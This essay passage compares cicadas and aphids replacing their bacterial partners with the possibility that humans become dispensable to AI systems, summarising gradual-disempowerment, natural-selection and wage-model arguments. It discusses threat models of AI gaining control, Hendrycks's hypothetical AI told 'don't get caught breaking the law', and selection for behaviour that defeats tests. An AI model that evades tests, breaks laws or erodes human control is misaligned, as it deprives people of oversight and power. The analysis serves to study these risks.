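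A host's dependence on its partner is a poor measure of how well the partner performs. An aphid may be sterile without *Buchnera* and still do better with a healthier replacement bacterium. Dependence protects a partner from being removed, because the host would fail too, but it protects the partner much less from being replaced.

### Cicadas that replaced a bacterium with a fungus

Many cicada species have two kinds of bacteria, *Sulcia* and *Hodgkinia*, which make different nutrients. In some cicadas, *Hodgkinia* has split into several lineages that each carry only some of the necessary genes, so the insect needs all of them. In extreme cases, the *Hodgkinia* genome consists of dozens of small circles of DNA with a few genes each.

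In *Recurrent symbiont recruitment from fungal parasites in cicadas*, Matsuura, Moriyama and colleagues (2018) examined 24 Japanese cicada species to see what had happened to their junior partners.

| Partner | Genome, in millions of DNA letters | What it can supply | Species that have it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Sulcia* | 0.24 to 0.28 | Most essential amino acids | 24 |
| *Hodgkinia* | Usually under 0.15 if not fragmented | Two amino acids, vitamin B12 and riboflavin | 9 |
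| Yeast-like fungus | 25.1 in the one sample sequenced | Almost all amino acids and vitamins | 15 |

Every species without *Hodgkinia* had the fungus, and no individual had both. Matsuura and colleagues also found the fungus in developing eggs, which shows that mothers pass it on as they do the bacteria. They estimate from the cicadas' family tree that a fungus replaced *Hodgkinia* at least three times. *Segregation of endosymbionts in complex symbiotic system of cicadas* found a similar division among six species, with *Hodgkinia* in two and the fungus in four. One of the six was also in the Japanese survey.

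The fungi are close relatives of *Ophiocordyceps* fungi that infect and kill cicadas. Young cicadas spend years underground, where they are often exposed to these parasites. Before killing its host, the parasite multiplies in the insect's body fluid as yeast-like cells. Matsuura and colleagues suggest that some fungi became milder and stayed at this stage, though they call the idea speculative. To become a lasting partner, a fungus would also have had to get into the cicada's eggs.

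The fungus in one cicada species can still grow on laboratory plates, so the partnership may be recent. The fungus has about 7,000 genes, including those for making the two amino acids that *Hodgkinia* supplied.

Matsuura and colleagues think *Hodgkinia*'s decay may have given cicadas more to gain from a fungus. But they compared living species and could not observe a replacement, so their survey does not show that decay came first. An established fungus might also have made *Hodgkinia* unnecessary, and *Hodgkinia* could then have decayed further and disappeared. Either way, the fungus and *Hodgkinia* must have lived in the cicadas together for a time, because the cicadas needed the nutrients in every generation.

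*Hodgkinia* had no more control over its transmission than *Sulcia*, yet only *Sulcia* survived in all 24 species. Sap-feeding insects have carried *Sulcia* for about 260 million years. Its larger share of the work may help explain its survival, but the sequenced fungus also seems able to make essential amino acids and has not displaced it. In *Paratrimastix*, too, the older partner persisted alongside a capable substitute.

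Some replacements were later replaced too. *Hodgkinia* had replaced an older bacterium called *Zinderia*, according to *Unity Makes Strength*, and Matsuura and colleagues estimate that one fungus has replaced another at least three times. The cicadas still needed the nutrients, but they could get them from a different microbe.

A few aphids have lost even *Buchnera*. A yeast-like fungus replaced it in one group, and a different bacterium replaced it in another. *Changing partners in an obligate symbiosis*, by Koga, Tsuchida and Fukatsu, describes an experiment in which a bacterium that aphids can normally live without compensated for the loss of *Buchnera*, so a new partner might already be available.

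Replacement can also be partial. Monnin, Jackson and colleagues (2020), in *Parallel Evolution in the Integration of a Co-obligate Aphid Symbiosis*, found that aphids have evolved a need for a second bacterium, *Serratia symbiotica*, at least four times. *Buchnera* first lost its genes for making riboflavin and a material used in bacterial cell walls, and the aphids came to depend on both bacteria. *Serratia* later took over some amino acid production as well, so *Buchnera* now supplies fewer of the aphids' nutrients, though they still need it.

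### Workers that a colony can replace one at a time

A sterile insect worker is subordinate in a different way, because the colony can survive the loss of any one worker but not of all of them. A honeybee queen cannot found a colony alone, and a colony without workers would soon die. But in summer a worker lives only about six weeks, and one death has little effect on a colony of thousands.

Some insect societies depend less on their helpers. West and colleagues note that breeders in social aphids can still reproduce without the sterile soldiers.

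Workers also share control over reproduction with the queen. Honeybee workers police one another's egg-laying, and they can raise a new queen when the old one fails, so a breeder can be replaceable too.

Kinship does little for a worker herself, but it protects her genes, because the workers that replace her carry many of them. *Hodgkinia* had no such protection, because the fungus that replaced it was unrelated. Even if two parts are equally easy to replace, how much of each survives depends on whether its replacement is related to it.

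Workers can disappear from a lineage even when they are kin to the queen. Some parasitic ants live in the nests of other ant species, whose workers feed them and raise their young, and several of these parasites no longer produce workers of their own. They still depend on the work, just as *Monocercomonoides* still needs iron–sulphur clusters after losing the mitochondria that used to make them.

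### How far do these cases support a forecast?

Earlier mergers are better evidence of what can happen to a junior partner than of what usually happens, partly because there are so few of them. Complex cells arose once, as far as anyone knows, and very few lineages have lost mitochondria completely. Insects provide more cases, but most involve sap-feeders with bacteria that supply nutrients. Related species also share their history, so the 15 cicada species in which a fungus has replaced the bacterium *Hodgkinia* may represent only three independent replacements.

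Surviving partners are also over-represented in studies of living species. Bennett and Moran warn that bacterial decay may limit where insects can live and so increase their risk of extinction. If a host dies out with its partner, such studies will miss both. Nobody knows how often this has happened, but suppose that 100 insect lineages acquire a bacterial partner. In 60 of them the partner decays and the insects die out, in 30 the partner survives, and in 10 another microbe replaces it. A biologist who studied only living insects would find the original partner in 30 of 40 lineages, or 75%, although it had survived in only 30% of the lineages that acquired it.

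Replacements can also be hard to count, because a bacterium that disappeared long ago may leave no trace in its host. A species that seems to have kept its first partner may have had several. Surveys of living species therefore miss both partnerships that went extinct and earlier partners that left no trace.

None of the partners could foresee the outcome or bargain over it. A mitochondrion could not refuse to give up a gene, and *Hodgkinia* could not withhold vitamins to make the cicada keep out rival fungi. A partner that could plan might keep the skills it needed to live alone, or make an agreement while the other side still depended on it. But a host with foresight could also replace its partner faster, by looking for a substitute or building one. Cicadas had to wait for a fungus to infect them, become less harmful and enter their eggs.

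These cases show that an essential partner can become dispensable. Both *Hodgkinia* and the mitochondria of *Monocercomonoides*'s ancestors once did work that their hosts could not live without. A partner that loses its independence can also survive even when a substitute exists. *Sulcia* has survived alongside a fungus that seems able to do its work, and nobody yet knows why.

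## Would humans remain necessary parts or become dispensable?

In Queller's comparison, partners of unlike kinds stay together because each supplies something the other cannot. This protects a partner only until the other can get the same thing elsewhere. Several cicada lineages still needed the amino acids that the bacterium *Hodgkinia* made, but they lost the bacterium once they had a fungus that could make the same amino acids. If a person and an AI system became one unit, the same reasoning would protect the person only until something else could do the person's part well enough.

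A machine could replace the human even if it did the job less well. Suppose the human part of a composite contributes 10 units and uses 4, a net gain of 6, while a machine contributes 9 and uses 1, a net gain of 8. The composite gains 2 units by replacing the human, so the human stays only if the composite would lose more than 2 by switching. If the gain recurs every year, the composite would recover even a one-time switching loss of 10 units in five years.

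Small changes to the example can save the human or make things worse.

| What changes | Human's net gain | Substitute's net gain | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 − 4 = 6 | 9 − 1 = 8 | Replacement, unless switching costs more than 2 |
| The human also does something worth 3 that no machine can do | 13 − 4 = 9 | 8 | The human stays |
| The substitute's contribution rises to 12 | 6 | 12 − 1 = 11 | Replacement, unless switching costs more than 5 |
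| Supporting a human comes to cost 11 | 10 − 11 = −1 | 8 | The composite does better without the human, even if it has no substitute |

Forecasts about the human part differ mainly over which row of this table will apply, and for how long.

### Could people and machines keep different strengths?

Heylighen and Agüera y Arcas both expect people to remain part of the larger system. The usual reason for such hopes is that people and machines are good at different things. *The Evolutionary Framework for Human-Machine Alignment* (2024), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, traces the idea to the computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider, who in 1960 described a human-machine symbiosis in which each partner's strengths make up for the other's weaknesses. Researchers now list empathy, creativity, ethical judgement and learning from a few examples among the human strengths.

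The preprint also explains that such a list is a poor guarantee because it depends on the machine's limits staying fixed. Some AI models already outperform people on parts of emotional intelligence tests. In some studies, a person working with an AI does no better than the AI alone, which in the example's terms means that the person contributes nothing and still costs 4.

The preprint relies on humans and technology evolving together to keep humans necessary, with AI giving each person a more direct connection to human culture. It concedes that people might still become the "redundant component". Evolving together does not guarantee this won't happen, since a few aphid lineages have replaced their bacterial symbiont *Buchnera* despite a long history with it.

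### Needed but subordinate

In his 2023 essay, Rainey expects people to stay useful but worries that they would become the subordinate partner, "with little to prevent AI from holding the upper hand". He accepts that which partner serves the other would partly be a matter of perspective, because both would probably have lost the ability to reproduce alone. He also suspects that people inside such a union would have little sense of having once been independent.

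Rainey's 2026 paper warns that humans could end up in an "essential but subordinate" role, and bases the warning on what happened to mitochondria. Rainey argues that selection on a whole does not depend on where its parts came from, so having created AI would not protect humans. Control could go to whichever part best coordinates reproduction, development and the flow of information.

The comparison shows that the founder of a merger can lose control, but little about how likely this is. In the complex cell, the host mostly kept control, and the bacterium that became the mitochondria lost it. Humans would be more like the host if families passed AI from parent to child, and more like the mitochondria if one AI system coordinated billions of people. Rainey's argument fits the second arrangement better, although on his account a single worldwide system without offspring would not form an evolutionary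 individual with humans.

Like the subordinate partners in earlier mergers, humans might then last or be replaced, with little power to influence which.

### Gradual disempowerment

The bleakest forecast does not require humans to merge with machines. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people tolerably well largely because they cannot run without human participation. People steer these institutions deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and also simply by being necessary. In the United States, consumer spending accounts for about 70% of the economy and workers' pay for about 60%, so companies need people as both customers and staff. States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, who can all refuse to cooperate.

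The process that Kulveit and colleagues fear would go roughly as follows:

1. Companies hand work and then decisions to AI because it is cheaper and faster. Those that insist on close human oversight lose business to those that do not.
2. People earn less of the economy's income, so their spending has less influence on what it produces.
3. Governments come to live on taxes from AI profits and have less reason to listen to citizens.
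4. Companies that have grown rich through AI use their money to influence laws and public opinion in favour of more AI.

This could happen even if no AI system seeks power and each one does exactly what its user asked. For the third step, Kulveit and colleagues point to "rentier states", which live mainly on income such as oil revenue and so can be less responsive to their citizens. The comparison supports the worry, but a country's history also matters. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one.

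The argument about culture resembles the story of the rabbits and the myxoma virus. An ideology that ruins the communities that believe in it tends to disappear with them, much as a virus that killed rabbits too quickly died out. If AI systems could preserve and spread ideas by themselves, an ideology could outlast the people it harmed, as a virus could if it had another host.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today but control a shrinking share of the economy and have little say in where society is going. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer meet their basic needs, perhaps because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. The early stages might look reassuring. In one trajectory Kulveit and colleagues sketch, wages rise and then collapse before automation is complete.

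Government could step in, for example by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues reply that this would only move the problem, because people would depend on the state for their food while the state no longer depended on them for revenue.

Hendrycks (2023) had earlier reached a similar conclusion in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* by applying natural selection to AI systems. They vary, new versions keep features of old ones, and some spread more than others, which matches Lewontin's conditions for natural selection. In his hypothetical examples, one company's AI produces good advertisements for a year, so the company stops checking them and lets it plan whole campaigns. Another company replaces the instruction "don't break the law" with "don't get caught breaking the law", which gives its AI more ways to succeed. Once AI systems develop their own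 successors, people also lose influence over the next generation, and thousands of generations could pass before anyone reacted.

This argument depends on who does the selecting. People bred wolves into dogs, which are tamer. At present companies and their customers choose which models spread, and they have reason to avoid a model that cheats them. Hendrycks would answer that competing companies reward results and may not see how an AI gets them. Ofria's digital organisms evolved to stop copying themselves whenever he tested them, so selection can favour behaviour that defeats a test.

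*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they assume AI will keep improving without interruption. If progress stopped while machines still lacked some essential ability, the people who supplied it would keep their bargaining power. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that the AI company Anthropic considers a stall possible, perhaps because of energy or chip shortages, but thinks it unlikely because it sees no sign of one yet.

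### Would comparative advantage keep people in work?

Economists commonly argue that people would still have work to do even if machines were better at everything, because people would keep a comparative advantage in some tasks. Someone has a comparative advantage in a task if they give up less than others do by spending time on it. *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, by the economics writer Noah Smith on Noahpinion, illustrates this with a doctor. A certain amount of computing power can produce $1,000 of value by running an AI doctor for an hour, or $2,000 by running an AI engineer. A human doctor produces only $200 in that hour. If the AI does the engineering and the human sees the patient, the total is $2,200. If the AI sees the patient instead, the total is only $1,000, because nobody does the engineering and the human is idle.

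In the earlier example, the same reasoning favors keeping the human and using the only available substitute elsewhere if it could add more than 2 units there. But if the composite can get a second substitute for the same resources, it can use one in each place. Comparative advantage therefore protects the human only if substitutes are scarce.

Noah Smith thinks humans will always be necessary, because AI needs compute, which is limited at any given time. He argues that this would hold even if AI became very cheap, since a richer society would find more uses for it. His argument shows that people would have something to sell, but not how much they could charge for it.

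Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, works out the price in a mathematical model. He assumes that enough compute can eventually do any job and that compute keeps growing. In the simplest version, where machines do some of every kind of work, total output Y is:

Y = A × (Q + H)

Q is the amount of compute, H is the compute machines would need to do everything people do, and A is the output per unit of compute. A worker earns A times the compute their work saves. If A is 1 and H is 10, the results are as follows.

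| Compute (Q) | Total output | Total pay | People's share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 10 | 50% |
| 90 | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| 990 | 1,000 | 10 | 1% |

Pay stops growing but does not fall, and nearly all the new income goes to the owners of compute. In the last row, if half of all workers stayed at home, output would fall by only 0.5%. Restrepo writes that "we would not be missed", whereas today the economy would collapse if half of us stopped working.

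Some work could remain entirely human. Restrepo suggests that the arts and hospitality, for example, might not be essential to growth, so nobody would bother to automate them completely. But if pay for this work rose above the cost of the compute needed to do it, employers would switch to machines.

The share in the last row may be a long way off. By the estimates Restrepo cites, the world's computers together perform about 10²¹ operations a second, and a human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. Total computing capacity would have to grow 80,000-fold to 8-million-fold to match eight billion brains. But doing someone's job may take far less compute than imitating their whole brain.

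Restrepo's result is more encouraging about wages than his title suggests. If compute and human skill are the only scarce resources, total wages end up at least as high as before such AI existed. If they were lower, some workers could set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to. But the zone would need land and energy, which people outside it may want for data centres.

### When work no longer pays for food

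The case in which trade continues but wages fall below the cost of living comes from Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can replace people in every kind of work.) Epoch AI adds land to a standard model of production:

Y = A × Lᵃ × Kᵇ × Wᶜ

L is labour, including AI workers, K is capital such as machines and buildings, W is land, and A is now the level of technology. The exponents a, b and c add up to 1. In a competitive market, a worker earns what one more worker would add to output. If labour and capital both grow m-fold while land and technology stay the same, this wage is multiplied by m⁻ᶜ.

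Suppose that c is 0.2 and that AI increases labour and capital 100-fold. The wage then falls to about 40% of its old level (100⁻⁰·² ≈ 0.4). Someone who earned 100 and needs 50 to live now earns 40. Employers will still hire them, and both sides gain from the trade, but the worker cannot live on the pay. Technology would have to become about 2.5 times as productive to restore the old wage.

When farmland limited production in the past, hunger eventually reduced the number of workers, which kept wages from staying below what people needed to survive. If AI workers cost less to run than a person costs to feed, they could keep working at wages below that level, and pay could stay too low for people indefinitely.

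Epoch AI expects new technology to keep wages up for many years, but not after innovation approaches physical limits. The article puts the chance that wages fall below subsistence at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100, though these figures are the writer's guesses rather than results of the model. Restrepo thinks the danger is smaller because AI would also help expand the supply of energy and usable land. He adds that combined income from wages and land would still rise, but this would not help people who own no land.

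Horses show how a worker can lose its job even when food is cheap. Noah Smith notes that horses kept their comparative advantage in pulling things after the car arrived, but the city land and human attention they required had become more valuable for other purposes, as in the last row of the opening table. *On comparative advantage and AGI* adds that people still keep horses, mostly for entertainment, but far fewer of them. No economic principle guarantees a job for everyone who wants one.

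Noah Smith accepts that AI could bid up the price of energy until people could not afford to eat. He expects governments to prevent this, and he favours laws limiting how much land and energy data centres can use. So in the worst case, his optimism depends on people keeping political control rather than on comparative advantage.

### What machines still need from people

AI still depends heavily on human work, though less than it used to in programming. Anthropic reports that its model Claude writes most of the company's code: 80% according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026), and over 90% according to The Decoder. Both figures come from Anthropic, and neither measures how much of the company's research is directed by AI.

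It is less certain how much of the research itself AI can do. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined Anthropic's February 2026 risk report in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). The report's evidence included a survey about how far AI could automate research, and METR warned that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. METR also thought the report overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it. The review's conclusions apply only to Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models.

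People are also needed to check what AI produces. The Next Web reports that human code review now limits how fast Anthropic can work. The company cites Amdahl's law, under which speeding up one part of a process helps only until another part becomes the slowest. Suppose a project takes eight days of coding and two of review. Even if AI wrote the code instantly, the project would still take two days, at most five times faster than before.

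When human work is a bottleneck, the people who do it are valuable, but everyone else has a strong reason to automate it. In mathematics, programs called proof assistants already automate some of the checking by verifying proofs written in a formal language.

AI's dependence on people is easier to see outside software. People build and staff chip factories, mine the metals, put up power lines and replace failed parts in data centres. Without any of this help, an AI system could not keep running for long, let alone make more of its own hardware. Restrepo's model assumes that machines will eventually do this work too, but it does not show that they can.

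Machines also need people for legal authority. An AI system generally cannot own property or answer for a debt in court, so a person or company has to do so. A legislature could abolish this need with a vote, unlike the need for electricity. Very few people may be enough to meet it, since one director could sign for thousands of AI agents. Kulveit and colleagues point out that human judges, officials and police can refuse to carry out a harmful order. If these people only approved an AI's decisions, the law would still require them, but they would no longer be a safeguard against such orders.

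Employers still need most people. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds no large-scale job losses in overall employment figures, though a third of the organisations surveyed expect AI to reduce their workforce in the coming year. Employment among software developers aged 22 to 25 has fallen nearly 20% since 2024. If AI is the cause, companies may be automating the junior jobs in which people learn senior work such as reviewing code.

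### Does control over copying protect people better than usefulness?

Being useful protects a part only while nothing else can do the same work with fewer resources. Control over reproduction can protect even a part that contributes nothing. Some genes, for example, get into more than the usual half of an animal's eggs or sperm without helping the animal. If people decided whether AI systems could be copied, they could likewise keep their place without being better than the machines at anything else.

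People largely control AI reproduction now, since companies decide when to train and copy their models. The inherited AI that Rainey describes would give parents a share of this control, because a family's AI would be copied only when a child was born. If a human-AI composite can reproduce only through human birth, it cannot discard its humans, despite what the opening table implies.

Allowing an AI to be copied only when a child is born makes the AI depend on people, but a similar rule could put people in a weaker position. If people could have children only with an approved AI, they would depend on the AI or on whoever approves it. Rainey mentions that powerful AI systems might impose such rules themselves. A law meant to keep humans in the composite would therefore need to control AI reproduction without giving anyone control over human reproduction.

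Control inside each composite is not enough if other composites can do without people, because those could become the majority even if no composite ever expelled its human. Suppose that composites with a human leave 6 descendants for every 8 left by composites without one, in line with the net gains in the example. If one composite in 1,000 has no human at the start, those without humans will be the majority after 25 generations. To prevent this, people would have to stop AI-only composites from starting or reproducing anywhere, not just refuse to form them.

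People's control over AI is also connected to their usefulness. Companies can stop copying a model, but this is harder when hospitals and power grids depend on it. If AI systems took over the design of their successors, people might still approve each new model without understanding what they were approving. The share of AI research that people still direct therefore matters more than their share of most other work. While it lasts, control over copying protects people better than usefulness does, but they could lose that control gradually without deciding to.

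### Can people set the terms?

People, unlike *Hodgkinia*, can see what might replace them and make rules in advance. Many societies already have rules that provide food and housing to children, pensioners and people too ill to work, even though they may contribute nothing to production. Similar rules could support people who become dispensable to the economy.

Kulveit and colleagues could reply that workers pay for this support and have the power to defend it. Pensioners can vote, and their working children care what happens to them. Nobody knows whether a society in which hardly anyone worked would keep the same promises without this pressure.

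People might still benefit from the machines that replaced them if they owned the compute. Restrepo suggests either paying everyone an income or treating compute as a public resource, like land, and sharing out what it earns. However, property rights last only while courts and police enforce them, so ownership would also depend on political control.

People can demand most while AI companies still need their work, their business and their permission to build data centres. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking the loss of this influence, for example by measuring how many major company decisions AI makes and counting AI's share of the economy separately from the shares of labour and capital. They admit that no one has "a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process.

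The greatest obstacle is that the people who set the terms also compete with one another. A company that keeps humans in charge may lose customers to one that doesn't, and a country that limits AI may fear a rival that won't. According to The Next Web, Anthropic has called for a verifiable global mechanism that could slow or pause advanced AI development. Such a mechanism would let companies hold back without simply losing ground to less careful ones. Unlike microbes, people can make this kind of agreement, but that ability will help little if they don't use it in time.

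### The species, most people and each person

Humanity may remain necessary even if almost no individual person is. Suppose that AI systems needed ten million people to maintain power plants and chip factories. Humanity would be an integral part of the system, but those workers would make up only about one person in 800. The Decoder reports another scenario, in which Anthropic imagines humans keeping control of AI's direction while companies of 100 people do the work of 10,000 or more. People would be in charge, but each company would need at least 9,900 fewer of them to do the same work.

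| Situation | Humanity | Most people | One particular person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines need a small skilled workforce | Integral | Dispensable | Replaceable, even in a needed job |
| Machines need no human work, but people own the compute | Dispensable to production, but secure while its property rights last | Able to live on what they own | Secure only with a fair share |
| AI businesses outbid people for land and energy | At risk | Unable to support themselves | Dependent on savings or protection |

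A person can also be dispensable to a composite and live well outside it. Turchin and Joslyn expected most people to live this way, as "human plankton", and McShea notes that people can still survive alone in the wild. Eight billion people living outside would need a great deal of farmland and energy, so their safety would depend on whether the composites left them enough.

Most employers can already replace any one worker, as a colony can replace any one worker bee. Workers have protected themselves partly by striking, which works only if the employer cannot replace all of them at once. A worker bee's genes live on in her relatives, but a person who loses their livelihood gains little if the human-machine composite still employs someone else.
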